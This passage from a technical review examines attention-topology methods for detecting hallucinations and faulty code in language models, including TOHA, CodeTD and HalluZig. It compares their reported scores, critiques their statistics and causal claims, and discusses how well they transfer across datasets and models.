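Frasca and colleagues also tested CHARM on NQ with a higher threshold for keeping an edge. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are right, averaged over possible cut-offs. With the usual threshold of 0.05, the graphs had about 14,900 edges on average and CHARM scored 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, only about 1,100 edges remained, but CHARM still scored 0.38, while the best probe scored 0.36. Within one head, a token can put a weight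 above 0.5 on at most one other token. Most of CHARM's performance therefore seems to come from a small number of very strong links, along with the tokens' attention to themselves. This fits the copying account of TOHA and is another reason to suspect that MTop-Div depends mostly on strong individual links.

### Tests by other groups

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of TOHA by a team that included none of its authors. Frasca and colleagues cite the method but leave it out of their main comparisons. *HalluZig* (2026) also applies topology to attention, but its comparisons are with LapEigvals and an attention score instead of TOHA. Van Dijk used TOHA's published number for comparison and did not rerun the method.

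Voronkova and colleagues tested TOHA on generated code, using its plain average and a classifier trained on the divergences from the selected heads. They report that CodeTD outperforms both. However, Barannikov co-authored both CodeTD and TOHA, and TOHA was not built to predict whether a program will fail its tests.

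## Trained topological classifiers for code and across layers

CodeTD and HalluZig both train a classifier on the topology of attention maps. CodeTD predicts whether a program will pass its tests. HalluZig follows the attention graph from one layer to the next and does not distinguish between prompt and response.

### Six features from every head

Voronkova and colleagues want to judge a program before anyone runs it, because tests can be missing, incomplete, expensive or unsafe. They feed the task description and the finished program to a code model and compute six features for each attention head:

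- the divergence of the program from the prompt, using connected components, as in TOHA
- the divergence of the prompt from the program, also using connected components
- two divergences based on cycles, one in each direction
- the average attention that prompt tokens put on themselves
- the average attention that program tokens put on themselves.

Each divergence is divided by the number of tokens on the side being attached. CodeLlama-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so at six features per head, each program gets 6,144 features.

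The prompt-to-program direction can detect omitted requirements that TOHA misses. If the task is to sort a list and remove duplicates but the program only sorts it, every program token may still have a strong link to the prompt, which gives a low TOHA score. But if no program token attends to "duplicates", that word may need a long edge to reach the program. The effect could be small, since the word can also connect through another prompt token.

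The calculation starts with all prompt tokens joined to one another and then adds the remaining edges from shortest to longest. A cycle forms when a path runs from one prompt token through program tokens to another prompt token. A triangle counts as filled as soon as it has all three edges, so a cycle through a single program token disappears at once, and a lasting cycle needs at least two.

Take prompt tokens $p_1$ and $p_2$ and program tokens $g_1$ and $g_2$. Token $g_1$ puts 0.7 of its attention on $p_1$ and 0.05 on $p_2$. Token $g_2$ puts 0.5 on $g_1$, 0.3 on $p_2$ and 0.1 on $p_1$. The edges enter in this order:

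| Length | Edge | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $g_1$–$p_1$ | $g_1$ joins the prompt |
| 0.5 | $g_2$–$g_1$ | $g_2$ joins the prompt |
| 0.7 | $g_2$–$p_2$ | the loop $p_1$–$g_1$–$g_2$–$p_2$ closes |
| 0.9 | $g_2$–$p_1$ | a shortcut splits the loop into two filled triangles |
| 0.95 | $g_1$–$p_2$ | no change |

The cycle lasts from 0.7 to 0.9 and adds 0.2 to the cycle divergence. The connected components give 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

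The paper is inconsistent about what these scores mean. Its description of the method states that a higher divergence means greater dissimilarity, but also that a low score indicates a detached program. By the definition, long edges raise the score, so a high score indicates detachment, as an appendix also states.

The explanation of why cycles should help has a similar problem. One appendix argues that detours collapse quickly in correct programs, which should make their cycle divergence small, but in another appendix's examples, correct programs have more and longer cycles than incorrect ones. This doesn't hurt detection, because the classifier learns from the labels which direction to use for each head.

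### A classifier trained on test results

The classifier is XGBoost, which builds small decision trees one after another, choosing each new tree to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether one head's divergence is above 0.4, and outputs a number. XGBoost adds up these numbers and converts the total into a probability that the program is correct, using the same formula as a linear probe. Voronkova and colleagues also tried logistic regression and two other classifiers, which scored about as well.

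Labels are easy to get for code because running the tests produces them. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the researchers had each model write 25 solutions per problem. They trained on four-fifths of the problems and tested on the rest, rotating until every problem had been tested. They kept all solutions to a problem on the same side of each split.

The main baseline is LapEigvals, which trains a classifier on the largest eigenvalues of each attention graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the edge weights. Voronkova and colleagues gave it the same type of classifier as CodeTD and as many eigenvalues as CodeTD has features. The original LapEigvals used logistic regression, so changing the classifier may have helped or hurt its performance.

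These are the ROC AUC values on HumanEval, multiplied by 100:

| Method | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | StarCoder2-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Magicoder-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOHA, plain average | 76.4 | 73.3 | 72.1 | 66.7 |
| Classifier on TOHA's heads | 78.1 | 73.7 | 77.5 | 70.6 |
| LapEigvals | 81.7 | 80.6 | 78.4 | 76.7 |
| Self-attention averages only | 84.2 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 79.4 |
| Self-attention and connected components | 85.7 | 83.4 | 80.6 | 80.5 |
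| CodeTD, all features | 86.4 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 79.3 |

CodeTD beats LapEigvals and both versions of TOHA on all four models. The CodeTD and TOHA papers share an author, Serguei Barannikov, so this comparison isn't an independent test of TOHA. In other programming languages (Java, Go, Rust and Lua), CodeTD has the highest score, or ties for it, in 16 of 19 combinations of model and language. Its scores fall when the training and test problems come from different benchmarks.

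Length explains little of this. Code is less likely to be correct when the prompt or program is longer, but for DeepSeek-Coder, prompt length alone scored only 58.0 and program length alone 58.5.

CodeTD needs many more labels than TOHA. When Voronkova and colleagues kept only a tenth of the training problems, about 325 programs, CodeTD's score for StarCoder2 fell from 82.5 to 71.0. TOHA's plain average scored 73.3 for the same model and normally needs only 50 to 100 labels.

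### How much topology contributes

The self-attention averages involve no topology, yet on their own they beat LapEigvals and both versions of TOHA on every model in the table. For DeepSeek-Coder, they score 84.2, and adding all the topological features raises this by 2.2 points. For StarCoder2, the full set scores 0.9 points lower than the averages alone.

The ablation covers six models on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. All features together beat self-attention alone in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the average gain across all 12 was 1.9 points. The largest gain was 5.8 points, for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on HumanEval. Topology therefore seems to add a little, but most of CodeTD's lead over TOHA doesn't depend on it.

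This may understate how much topology contributes, because the researchers always added it last. If self-attention and the divergences carry some of the same information, the gain from that shared information is attributed to whichever is added first. A classifier trained on the divergences from all heads, without self-attention, would show how well topology does alone.

### Wrong programs or hard problems

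Some of CodeTD's features can't help distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one for the same problem. Prompt tokens can't attend to the program that comes after them, so the average attention they put on themselves is identical for all 25 solutions to a problem.

One of these averages, from head 22 of layer 7, alone has a ROC AUC of 74.6 for CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval. It can only work by identifying problems the model tends to fail. Voronkova and colleagues picked it from thousands of features, so the figure is probably too high. The average also did well in Go, Java and Rust, but those tests use translations of the same problems.

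A ROC AUC pooled over all problems mixes two different skills, recognizing that a problem is hard and finding the mistake in a particular program. The pooled RAGTruth scores had the same weakness. Recognizing hard problems is still useful to someone deciding which programs to review.

Selecting among several solutions to one problem is a better test. Voronkova and colleagues had CodeTD choose the solution it rated most likely to be correct and measured pass@1, the percentage of problems whose chosen solution passes. For DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, pass@1 was 39.1 with a random choice and 56.7 with CodeTD. Features that are the same for every candidate can't produce this gain on their own, so CodeTD must also detect something about the programs themselves.

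On HumanEval, the gain was 12 to 18 points for four models but only 1.8 for Magicoder, which is well within the noise. On MBPP, with five candidates per problem, the gains were 3 to 9 points. These gains are measured only against choosing a program at random. Choosing the program to which the model gave the highest average token probability would be a fairer baseline and would take little compute.

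CodeTD also rejects many correct programs. For DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, about 40 per cent of the test programs were correct, and CodeTD rejected more than a third of these, or 14.6 per cent of all test programs. Most of the wrong programs it accepted ran but gave the wrong output, and these made up 4.9 per cent of all test programs.

Many systems take the most probable token at each step instead of sampling, so they produce one solution per problem. In this setting, the HumanEval score was 83.9 for DeepSeek-Coder, 73.7 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 68.3 for Magicoder. Some of the drop may be due to the smaller training set, since each problem now supplied one example instead of 25.

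### A larger model as judge

Another way to check code without running it is to ask a language model whether it is correct. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, did this for DeepSeek-Coder's MBPP solutions:

| Detector | ROC AUC × 100 |
|---|---|
| CodeTD | 81.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.9 |
| Both combined | 93.2 |

In its written reasoning, R1 stepped through the code on the unit tests, which is close to running it. R1 is the better detector here, and newer reasoning models would probably do better still. Weaker judges do much worse. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 67.4 when judging its own HumanEval solutions, while CodeTD scored 85.0 using that model's attention.

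The gain from combining CodeTD with R1 may come partly from how the test was scored. R1 answered only yes or no, so all the programs it approved tied. Any graded score better than guessing would break these ties and raise the result. A graded confidence score from R1 would be a stricter baseline.

CodeTD probably needs less compute than a judge of R1's size, but computing features for all heads still raised CodeLlama-7B's average time per problem on HumanEval from 6.2 seconds to 11.5. Voronkova and colleagues found that 5 per cent of the features were enough to keep nearly the same score on MBPP, which should reduce the extra time. For CodeLlama-7B, that is still about 300 features, so the signal is spread more widely than in TOHA's tests on text, where one head worked well.

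### The prompt-masking test

CodeTD rests on the idea that programs go wrong when a model's attention drifts away from the prompt. To test this, Voronkova and colleagues masked half of the tokens in the middle of the HumanEval prompts and measured what happened to the generated code:

| Model | Prompt | Programs that pass the tests | Programs with valid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | intact | 25.9% | 92.0% |
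| CodeLlama-7B | masked | 15.0% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | intact | 34.8% | 95.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | masked | 19.5% | 90.9% |

They conclude that the experiment establishes a direct causal mechanism, in which less attention to the prompt leads to more functional errors.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because masking removes information as well as attention. If the masked half of a prompt includes the instruction to remove duplicates, the model will fail however closely it attends to the rest, and so would a human programmer. The results show only that models need the task description to solve the task.

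A better experiment would leave the prompt intact and reduce the attention weights from the program to the prompt in selected heads. As a control, it would reduce other weights in the same heads by the same amount. If only the first change made programs fail, reduced attention to the prompt would be a likely cause.

### HalluZig: following loops through the layers

*HalluZig*, a January 2026 paper from Purdue University, starts from the idea that a grounded response keeps its attention on the same evidence from layer to layer, while a hallucinated one has patterns that form and fall apart. Its method works as follows:

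1. In each layer, average the attention maps of all heads.
2. Keep the top 10 per cent of the weights as edges. This gives one graph per layer, always with the same tokens as nodes.
3. Between each pair of neighbouring layers, insert a graph with all the edges of both.
4. Move through the sequence and record the layer at which each loop appears and the layer at which it disappears.
5. Discard loops that last fewer than five layers.
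6. Turn the remaining pairs of layers into a list of numbers and give it to a classifier.

Steps 3 and 4 are called zigzag persistence. TOHA and CodeTD use topological methods that only add edges. Attention links both form and break between layers, so HalluZig uses a method that also allows removals. Going from layer 10 to the combined graph adds edges, and going from there to layer 11 removes edges. A loop that exists in all three graphs persists from layer 10 to layer 11.

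For example, suppose layer 10 links token A to B, B to C, and C to A. All three links remain in layer 14, but in layer 15 the link between C and A drops out of the top 10 per cent. The loop ends there, even if another loop through A and C forms at the same time, because these graphs have no filled triangles and a loop lasts only as long as all its edges do.

The version that usually scored highest plots each loop as a point, with its first layer on one axis and its last layer on the other. It blurs the points into an image of 32 by 32 cells. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 or 500 decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data.

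The paper's main tables give the best of several runs with different random seeds, and an appendix gives averages over five. The difference matters:

| Dataset | Model | Best baseline | HalluZig, best run | HalluZig, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA | Llama-2-7B | 72.3 (LLM-Check) | 82.1 | 78.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 (LapEigvals) | 73.3 | 65.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 58.1 (LLM-Check) | 64.1 | 62.1 |
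| NQ-Open | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8 (LapEigvals) | 73.0 | 68.3 |
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.2-3B | 69.4 (AttnEigvals) | 71.2 | 67.3 |

The values are ROC AUC multiplied by 100. AttnEigvals uses the eigenvalues of the attention map itself. FAVA contains human-labelled passages, while TruthfulQA and NQ-Open are question sets that GPT-4o-mini labelled. HalluZig still leads on FAVA and TruthfulQA when its scores are averaged, but on NQ-Open its average is below the best baseline for both models.

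Unlike these three datasets, the summaries in RAGTruth test whether an answer agrees with a supplied document. HalluZig's best run on them with Llama-2-7B scored 73.4, compared with 54.2 for LLM-Check. TOHA scored 56 to 60 on RAGTruth summaries in its own paper. HalluZig was trained on the dataset's full training set, so the gap between HalluZig and TOHA may reflect the number of labels more than the choice of topology.

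Text length could explain part of these results. The number of independent loops in a graph is

$$\text{edges} - \text{tokens} + \text{connected pieces}$$

Because HalluZig keeps a fixed share of the attention weights, the length of the text nearly determines the number of loops. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 token pairs. Keeping a tenth of them gives 495 edges and, if the graph is connected, 396 loops. A text of 200 tokens would have 1,791 loops. Longer summaries have more room for an unsupported claim, so a classifier that only counted loops might do better than chance. The paper has no baseline that uses length alone.

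Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. HalluZig's F1 was 12.8 per cent higher than the F1 from ordinary topological features computed separately for each layer. Those features should also depend on length, so tracking loops between layers seems to help.

HalluZig reached over 98 per cent of its final F1 using only the first 70 per cent of the layers. This fits with TOHA, whose recurring heads in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B are in layers 8 to 19 of 32. But the two methods probably measure different things, because HalluZig averages attention across heads. If one head out of 32 puts a weight of 0.8 on a copied word and the others ignore it, the average is 0.025, and the link may not make the top 10 per cent. The HalluZig paper acknowledges that averaging can hide a strong signal from a single head. It also reports that a classifier trained on one model's attention works to some extent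 on another's.

### Comparing heads instead of tokens

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, apply topology to attention by treating each head as a point. They flatten the attention map of each head in the last 15 layers into a vector and measure the distances between the vectors. They then join heads at increasing distances and add up the ranges of distance over which separate clusters persist, a total they call fragmentation. They compute the same total for loops.

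Their questions had no supplied text. Some asked for facts, and others asked about things that don't exist, such as an invented disease:

| Type of question | Mean fragmentation | Mean loop lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Strange but true facts | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Plausible inventions | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| Obvious inventions | 12.4 | 0.3 |

Heads attend less alike when the question is about something invented. The differences are large, but the paper reports no spread, sample sizes or detection score, so it doesn't show how well fragmentation would identify a single bad answer. The table also compares types of question instead of correct and incorrect answers to the same question.

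Length may also contribute here. The squared distance between two heads is a sum over all tokens, so it tends to grow with the length of the text, and Mason and Anand note that fabricated answers tend to be wordier. But length alone would also make loops last longer, whereas loops are much shorter-lived for fabricated answers.

The paper's main detector is the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a ROC AUC of 75.7 on the same scale. Mason and Anand describe the topological analysis as "not load-bearing" for their claims. At most, the analysis suggests that topology may reflect something about made-up content even when there is no document for the answer to attach to.

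## Transfer between datasets and between models

A detector is much more useful if nobody has to rebuild it for every new dataset or model. The papers on TOHA, CodeTD and HalluZig all report that their methods transfer, but they mean different things by it. There are four separate claims:

| Claim | What stays the same | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe works on a new model | only the procedure, since each model gets new labels and a new choice of heads or a new classifier | TOHA on five models, CodeTD on ten |
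| A detector works on a new dataset | the model, plus its chosen heads or trained classifier | TOHA on Mistral-7B, CodeTD on two benchmarks |
| One model's attention can judge another model's response | the response, which a different model reads | CodeTD on code, HalluZig on summaries |
| A trained detector runs unchanged on another model | the classifier itself | HalluZig on two models |

### Fresh calibration on each model

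TOHA's main results test only the recipe. For each model and dataset, Bazarova and colleagues chose the heads again, using 100 labelled responses from the same dataset. Three of the datasets cover all five models:

| Model | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
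| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

TOHA beats guessing in every case, so the method doesn't depend on one particular model, but its performance varies. The two newest models have the lowest scores on CoQA, and Qwen2.5-7B is also well behind the others on SQuAD. Some of TOHA's most practical properties are supported only by results from Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B: 50 labels are enough, a single head already works well, and copying heads can replace labels.

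Voronkova and colleagues tested CodeTD on a wider range of sizes, using ten code models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters. On HumanEval, CodeTD's ROC AUC (multiplied by 100) was 85.0 for the smallest model and 84.1 to 88.2 for the three largest, so the signal is still present at 34 billion parameters. The average log-probability of the generated tokens scored 67.0 to 72.9 on those three. The comparison for large models leaves out LapEigvals, usually the strongest baseline on the smaller ones, so CodeTD may not keep its lead over other attention-based detectors at that size.

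### TOHA's heads on other datasets

Bazarova and colleagues tested transfer between datasets by choosing attention heads with labels from one dataset and scoring responses from another. They tried every pairing of five datasets, but only for Mistral-7B. On the two news summary datasets, CNN/DM and XSum, heads chosen on other datasets performed within a standard deviation of heads chosen on the target dataset. On MS MARCO, CoQA and SQuAD, they claim only that TOHA remains competitive, which suggests larger losses there.

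For the summaries, the paper also reports t-tests that compare the transferred heads with the usual ones. The p-values were:

| Heads chosen on | Tested on CNN/DM | Tested on XSum |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| CNN/DM | – | 0.75 |
| CoQA | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| SQuAD | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| XSum | 0.52 | – |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the heads work equally well. Each average comes from five runs. If the scores in both groups have a standard deviation of $s$, the t-test gives a p-value below 0.05 only when the averages differ by more than

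$$2.31 \times s\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}} \approx 1.46\,s$$

On CNN/DM, $s$ is 0.09, so the difference would have to exceed 0.13 to be significant. TOHA usually scores 0.60 there, so its score with the transferred heads could have dropped to 0.50, the level of guessing, without the difference being significant. On XSum, a drop from 0.66 to 0.59 would also not have been significant.

The same test would be far more sensitive on CoQA, where TOHA scores 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A loss of 0.015 would be significant there, but the paper gives no p-values for CoQA.

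The April 2025 version of the paper provides better evidence. Its heads, chosen on MS MARCO questions, scored about 0.02 lower on CoQA for Mistral-7B and 0.04 lower for Llama-2-7B than the heads chosen on CoQA itself in the published version. The two versions also differ in how the heads are chosen. Transfer is good here, since the two datasets differ in their questions, answer length and labelling. This also fits the finding that some heads rank near the top on several datasets.

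Even if the heads transfer perfectly, the cut-off for flagging a response may not. Suppose grounded and hallucinated responses have average scores of 0.3 and 0.5 on a dataset of short answers, but 0.5 and 0.6 on a dataset of long ones. The same heads could separate the classes well in both datasets, but a cut-off of 0.4 that worked on the short answers would flag nearly every long one. ROC AUC doesn't measure this problem because it only compares responses within the same dataset. The labels needed to set a new cut-off could also be used to choose the heads again.

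### CodeTD on another benchmark

CodeTD fits a classifier to thousands of features, so it has more to lose than TOHA when the data change. Voronkova and colleagues trained it on HumanEval and tested it on MBPP, and then did the reverse. The table compares the results with CodeTD trained and tested on the same benchmark, and with average log-probability, which needs no training:

| Model | HumanEval: trained on HumanEval | HumanEval: trained on MBPP | HumanEval: log-probability | MBPP: trained on MBPP | MBPP: trained on HumanEval | MBPP: log-probability |
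|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | 82.5 | 66.0 | 71.8 | 81.4 | 67.7 | 63.8 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 85.6 | 80.3 | 65.0 | 83.4 | 69.5 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 86.4 | 72.4 | 69.1 | 81.2 | 69.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.6 | 65.8 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 70.9 | 60.3 |
| Magicoder-6.7B | 79.3 | 56.9 | 69.8 | 80.7 | 73.5 | 63.8 |

CodeTD beats all baselines in eight of ten transfers, but its score drops by 13 points on average. Magicoder's score on HumanEval falls from 79.3 to 56.9, not far above guessing. CodeTD's average lead over log-probability is only 0.2 points when it moves from MBPP to HumanEval, compared with 8.6 points in the other direction.

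The average losses under transfer are close, at 13.0 points for CodeTD and 14.5 for LapEigvals, and the largest single drop is CodeTD's. The paper nevertheless argues that CodeTD is more stable, and attributes this to a mathematical guarantee about topological features. For the connected components, the guarantee is that if no attention weight changes by more than 0.01, the average edge length in the minimum spanning forest can't change by more than 0.01 either. This only covers small changes to one graph, whereas moving to another benchmark changes the tokens, and with them the number of nodes and the whole pattern of weights.

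Topology does seem to help with transfer, though. For four models, the paper also tested a classifier that used only the tokens' average attention to themselves. Adding all the topological features raised the transferred scores by 3.4 points on average. For the same models, the gain was 2.2 points when the classifier was trained and tested on one benchmark. The difference between the two gains is small, and for StarCoder2 the topological features lowered one of the two transferred scores.

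Voronkova and colleagues suspect that the prompt format causes much of the loss. Their HumanEval prompts contained only the task, while their MBPP prompts also included a solved example. This is plausible, because a solved example changes the attention among the prompt tokens and gives the program more text to attach to. Running MBPP without the example would test this. If the format is the cause, CodeTD should transfer much better.

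Individual features can show a similar loss. In StarCoder2, the average attention that prompt tokens put on themselves in head 20 of layer 23 scores 69.2 on HumanEval but 50.7 on MBPP. The same feature works well on HumanEval problems translated into Go, Rust and Lua, so a feature can carry over to another programming language and still fail on new problems. One of CodeLlama's divergences, from head 23 of layer 11, does carry over between the benchmarks, scoring 69.1 on both.

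### Do probes transfer any worse?

Bazarova and colleagues describe poor transfer between tasks as a weakness of classifiers trained on hidden vectors. Results from Frasca and colleagues suggest that classifiers trained on attention can have the same weakness. They trained their token-level detectors on Llama-2-7B's answers (NQ) and tested them on its summaries (CNN), and then did the reverse:

| Method | CNN: trained on CNN | CNN: trained on NQ | NQ: trained on NQ | NQ: trained on CNN |
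|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, layer 24 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Lookback Lens, tuned | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CHARM | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The probe loses 0.08 in one direction and 0.09 in the other. Lookback Lens, which uses only attention, loses 0.06 and 0.10, and the graph neural network CHARM loses 0.11 and 0.09. No method transfers best in both directions. Using attention is therefore not enough to make a detector transfer better than a probe, at least on these two datasets.

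In their paper's title, Dubanowska and colleagues conclude more harshly that such detectors fail to generalize to new kinds of data. The probe in the table above still does better than chance on the new dataset, but with a ROC AUC of 0.63 or 0.64 it would miss many hallucinations or raise many false alarms.

TOHA's apparent loss of 0.02 to 0.04 between MS MARCO and CoQA is smaller than any of these, perhaps because it fits no weights and so has less to overfit. But TOHA scored whole responses, while Frasca and colleagues scored single tokens, and the datasets were different. A fair comparison would use the same 100 labels to choose TOHA's heads and to train a probe, then test both on every other dataset.

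### One model reading another model's response

The code model whose attention CodeTD uses doesn't have to be the model that wrote the program. Voronkova and colleagues tried several combinations on HumanEval. Each row in the table is a generating model, and each column is a feature-extracting model, whose attention CodeTD used:

| Program written by | StarCoder2-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Magicoder-6.7B | DeepSeek-Coder-33B |
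|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | 82.5 | 89.5 | 87.0 | 91.7 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 81.0 | 86.4 | 85.7 | 89.0 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 80.4 | 85.3 | 81.6 | 87.7 | 86.3 |
| Magicoder-6.7B | 70.9 | 74.7 | 79.0 | 79.3 | 81.2 |

For each model's programs, the best score comes from another model's attention. On StarCoder2's programs, its own attention scores the lowest of the five, at 82.5, compared with 91.7 for Magicoder's.

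The researchers most likely trained a new classifier for each combination of models when testing what the paper calls cross-model transferability, although the paper doesn't state this. If so, the results don't show that a trained classifier can move from one feature-extracting model to another. A classifier trained on one model's features can't accept another's, because the models have different numbers of heads and so produce different numbers of features. The scores also match CodeTD's ordinary cross-validated results when the same model wrote the programs and extracted the features.

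*HalluZig* reports a similar result on text. It took summaries that Llama-2-7B had written for RAGTruth and ran other models on them. The best run scored 73.4 with Llama-2-7B's own attention, 72.9 with Llama-2-13B's and 74.5 with Mistral-7B's. Knowing which model wrote the summary and having access to it made almost no difference. The earlier study of open-weight proxy analyzers found much the same for hidden vectors, where seven models gave similar scores on RAGTruth.

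The signal must at least partly reflect how a model reads finished text, because Magicoder's attention helps to identify faulty programs that StarCoder2 wrote. A loosely attached response therefore does not necessarily show that something went wrong during writing, such as the model's attention drifting away from the prompt. When a model reads its own response, the effects of reading and writing are hard to tell apart, because running the same model over the same tokens reproduces the attention it had while writing.

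This fits the copying account of TOHA, because a copying head in any model would have no matching text in the document to attend to when processing an unsupported detail. TOHA should then also work when a different model processes the response, but this is still a prediction, since Bazarova and colleagues always used the model that generated the response. The copying account also makes the name "hallucination-aware" slightly misleading, because a head could respond to missing text even if nothing inside the model marks the detail as made up.

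Models that are better at writing code also tend to be better at judging it. Of the four smaller models, Magicoder solves the most HumanEval problems and its attention gives the highest average score, while StarCoder2 solves the fewest and its attention gives the lowest. A model that can solve a problem may process a wrong solution differently. However, part of the result may come from CodeTD detecting hard problems, since a problem that is hard for one model is often hard for others. To separate these explanations, researchers could test whether Magicoder's attention can be used to pick the correct program from several that StarCoder2 wrote for the same problem.

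### Running a trained detector on another model

Of these three papers, only *HalluZig* directly tests a trained classifier on another model. The researchers trained a classifier on loops in Vicuna-7B's attention graphs, using the FAVA passages, and applied it without retraining to the same kind of features from Llama-3-8B. It beat LLM-Check's attention score, which needs no training, by 3 per cent. When they trained on Llama-3-8B and tested on Vicuna-7B, the margin was 7 per cent.

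Some of the classifier's advantage over the baseline clearly transfers between models, but much of it is lost. A classifier trained on Llama-3-8B's own features beats the same baseline by 14 points in ROC AUC, 10 in F1 and 8 in accuracy. For Vicuna-7B, the leads are 12, 20 and 11 points. Whichever measure the 3 and 7 per cent refer to, the transferred classifier does noticeably worse than one trained for the model. The paper's scores for classifiers trained on the same model are the best of several runs, which probably exaggerates the gap somewhat.

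FAVA supplies finished passages, so both models can process the same ones. If a passage appeared in the training set with Vicuna's features and in the test set with Llama's, the classifier could score higher by recognising the passage, for example by its length. The strictest test would change both the model and the passages.

One can attempt this kind of transfer with HalluZig because it averages the attention of all the heads in a layer. Its classifier uses only the layers in which loops appear and disappear, and both models have 32 layers. TOHA and CodeTD use individual heads, which makes this transfer harder.

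### Finding the same heads in another model

A head's number has no meaning outside its own model. The heads in a layer compute their contributions separately and the layer adds them up, so swapping heads 3 and 16, along with all their learned matrices, would not change the model's output. Training starts from random values, so a copying head need not end up in the same place each time a model is trained. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but the heads that recur across TOHA's datasets are in different places in the two models.

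Closely related models are an exception. Magicoder is a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Voronkova and colleagues listed the three single features that worked best across programming languages for each model, and two of the three were the same for both. One was a divergence from head 11 of layer 30, which scored 67.5 for DeepSeek-Coder and 68.8 for Magicoder on Python. Fine-tuning changes a model's existing heads without rearranging them, so someone who calibrates TOHA on a base model could reasonably try the same heads on its fine-tuned versions.

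For unrelated models, copying scores can be used to find equivalent heads without hallucination labels. TOHA's results with the top four copying heads suggest that this approach works better for some models than for others.

Combining copying scores with calibration might work better than either method alone. The scores could narrow the choice to 25 candidate heads, and calibration on a small labeled set could then select among them. In the earlier example with 50 labels, the largest difference due to chance among 1,024 uninformative heads was about 0.045. Among 25 it would be about 0.028, so a real difference would be easier to detect. However, this approach would miss any useful heads outside the top 25.

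Another option is to run both models on the same unlabelled responses and look for heads in the two models whose divergences rise and fall together. Each head gives one number per response, so this would work even if the models tokenize the text differently. Neither idea appears in the TOHA paper, and both still need testing.

### Models that nobody has tested

The text experiments with TOHA and HalluZig use models of up to 13 billion parameters. *HalluZig* describes its patterns as a basic property of transformers and therefore predicts that they will appear in models of 70 billion parameters or more, but it reports no results for models of that size. CodeTD's results on models of 33 and 34 billion parameters are encouraging, though they concern code.

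Bazarova and colleagues say TOHA needs further validation on GPT-4 and Claude. Users of these models can't see the attention weights, so they can't run TOHA on them directly. The responses could instead be passed through an open model, as in the CodeTD experiments. RAGTruth already contains human-labelled responses from GPT-4, so testing this approach on GPT-4 would need no new labelling.

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and it isn't obvious where these steps belong in the graph. Suppose the library's assistant writes in its reasoning that libraries often close at 4 on Saturdays, and then answers "It closes at 4." A short edge can connect the "4" in the answer to the "4" in the reasoning. If the reasoning counts as part of the prompt, this edge makes the answer look well supported. If the reasoning counts as part of the response, the unsupported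 step is one long edge among perhaps hundreds. Leaving the reasoning out of the graph could make even correct answers look detached, because much of their attention goes to the omitted tokens. None of the three papers tests its detector on a reasoning model, and the CodeTD paper uses DeepSeek R1 only as a judge.

Long documents are also largely untested. Voronkova and colleagues grouped programming problems by prompt length, but their longest group begins at only 500 tokens. In that group, CodeTD scored 56 for DeepSeek-Coder and 76 for CodeLlama, with standard deviations of 16 and 13 points, so the results are inconclusive. They also tried splitting long inputs into chunks and computing features for each chunk separately. The four scores reported for this experiment are identical to those for another, in which CodeTD judged unfinished programs, so at least one of the tables is probably wrong.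 Splitting would suit TOHA poorly anyway, because a response token can't attach to a passage in a different chunk.

Long documents need not require too much memory, because TOHA ignores the distances between prompt tokens and needs only the attention map's rows for the response. For a document of 100,000 tokens and a response of 200, those rows take about 40 megabytes per head at two bytes per entry, compared with about 20 gigabytes for the full map. Ten heads would need 0.4 gigabytes. Choosing the heads takes more memory, since 1,024 heads would need about 41 gigabytes for each response unless the software processed them a few at a time. Even with enough memory, TOHA's accuracy would depend on whether the copying heads still find the right passage among 100,000 tokens.
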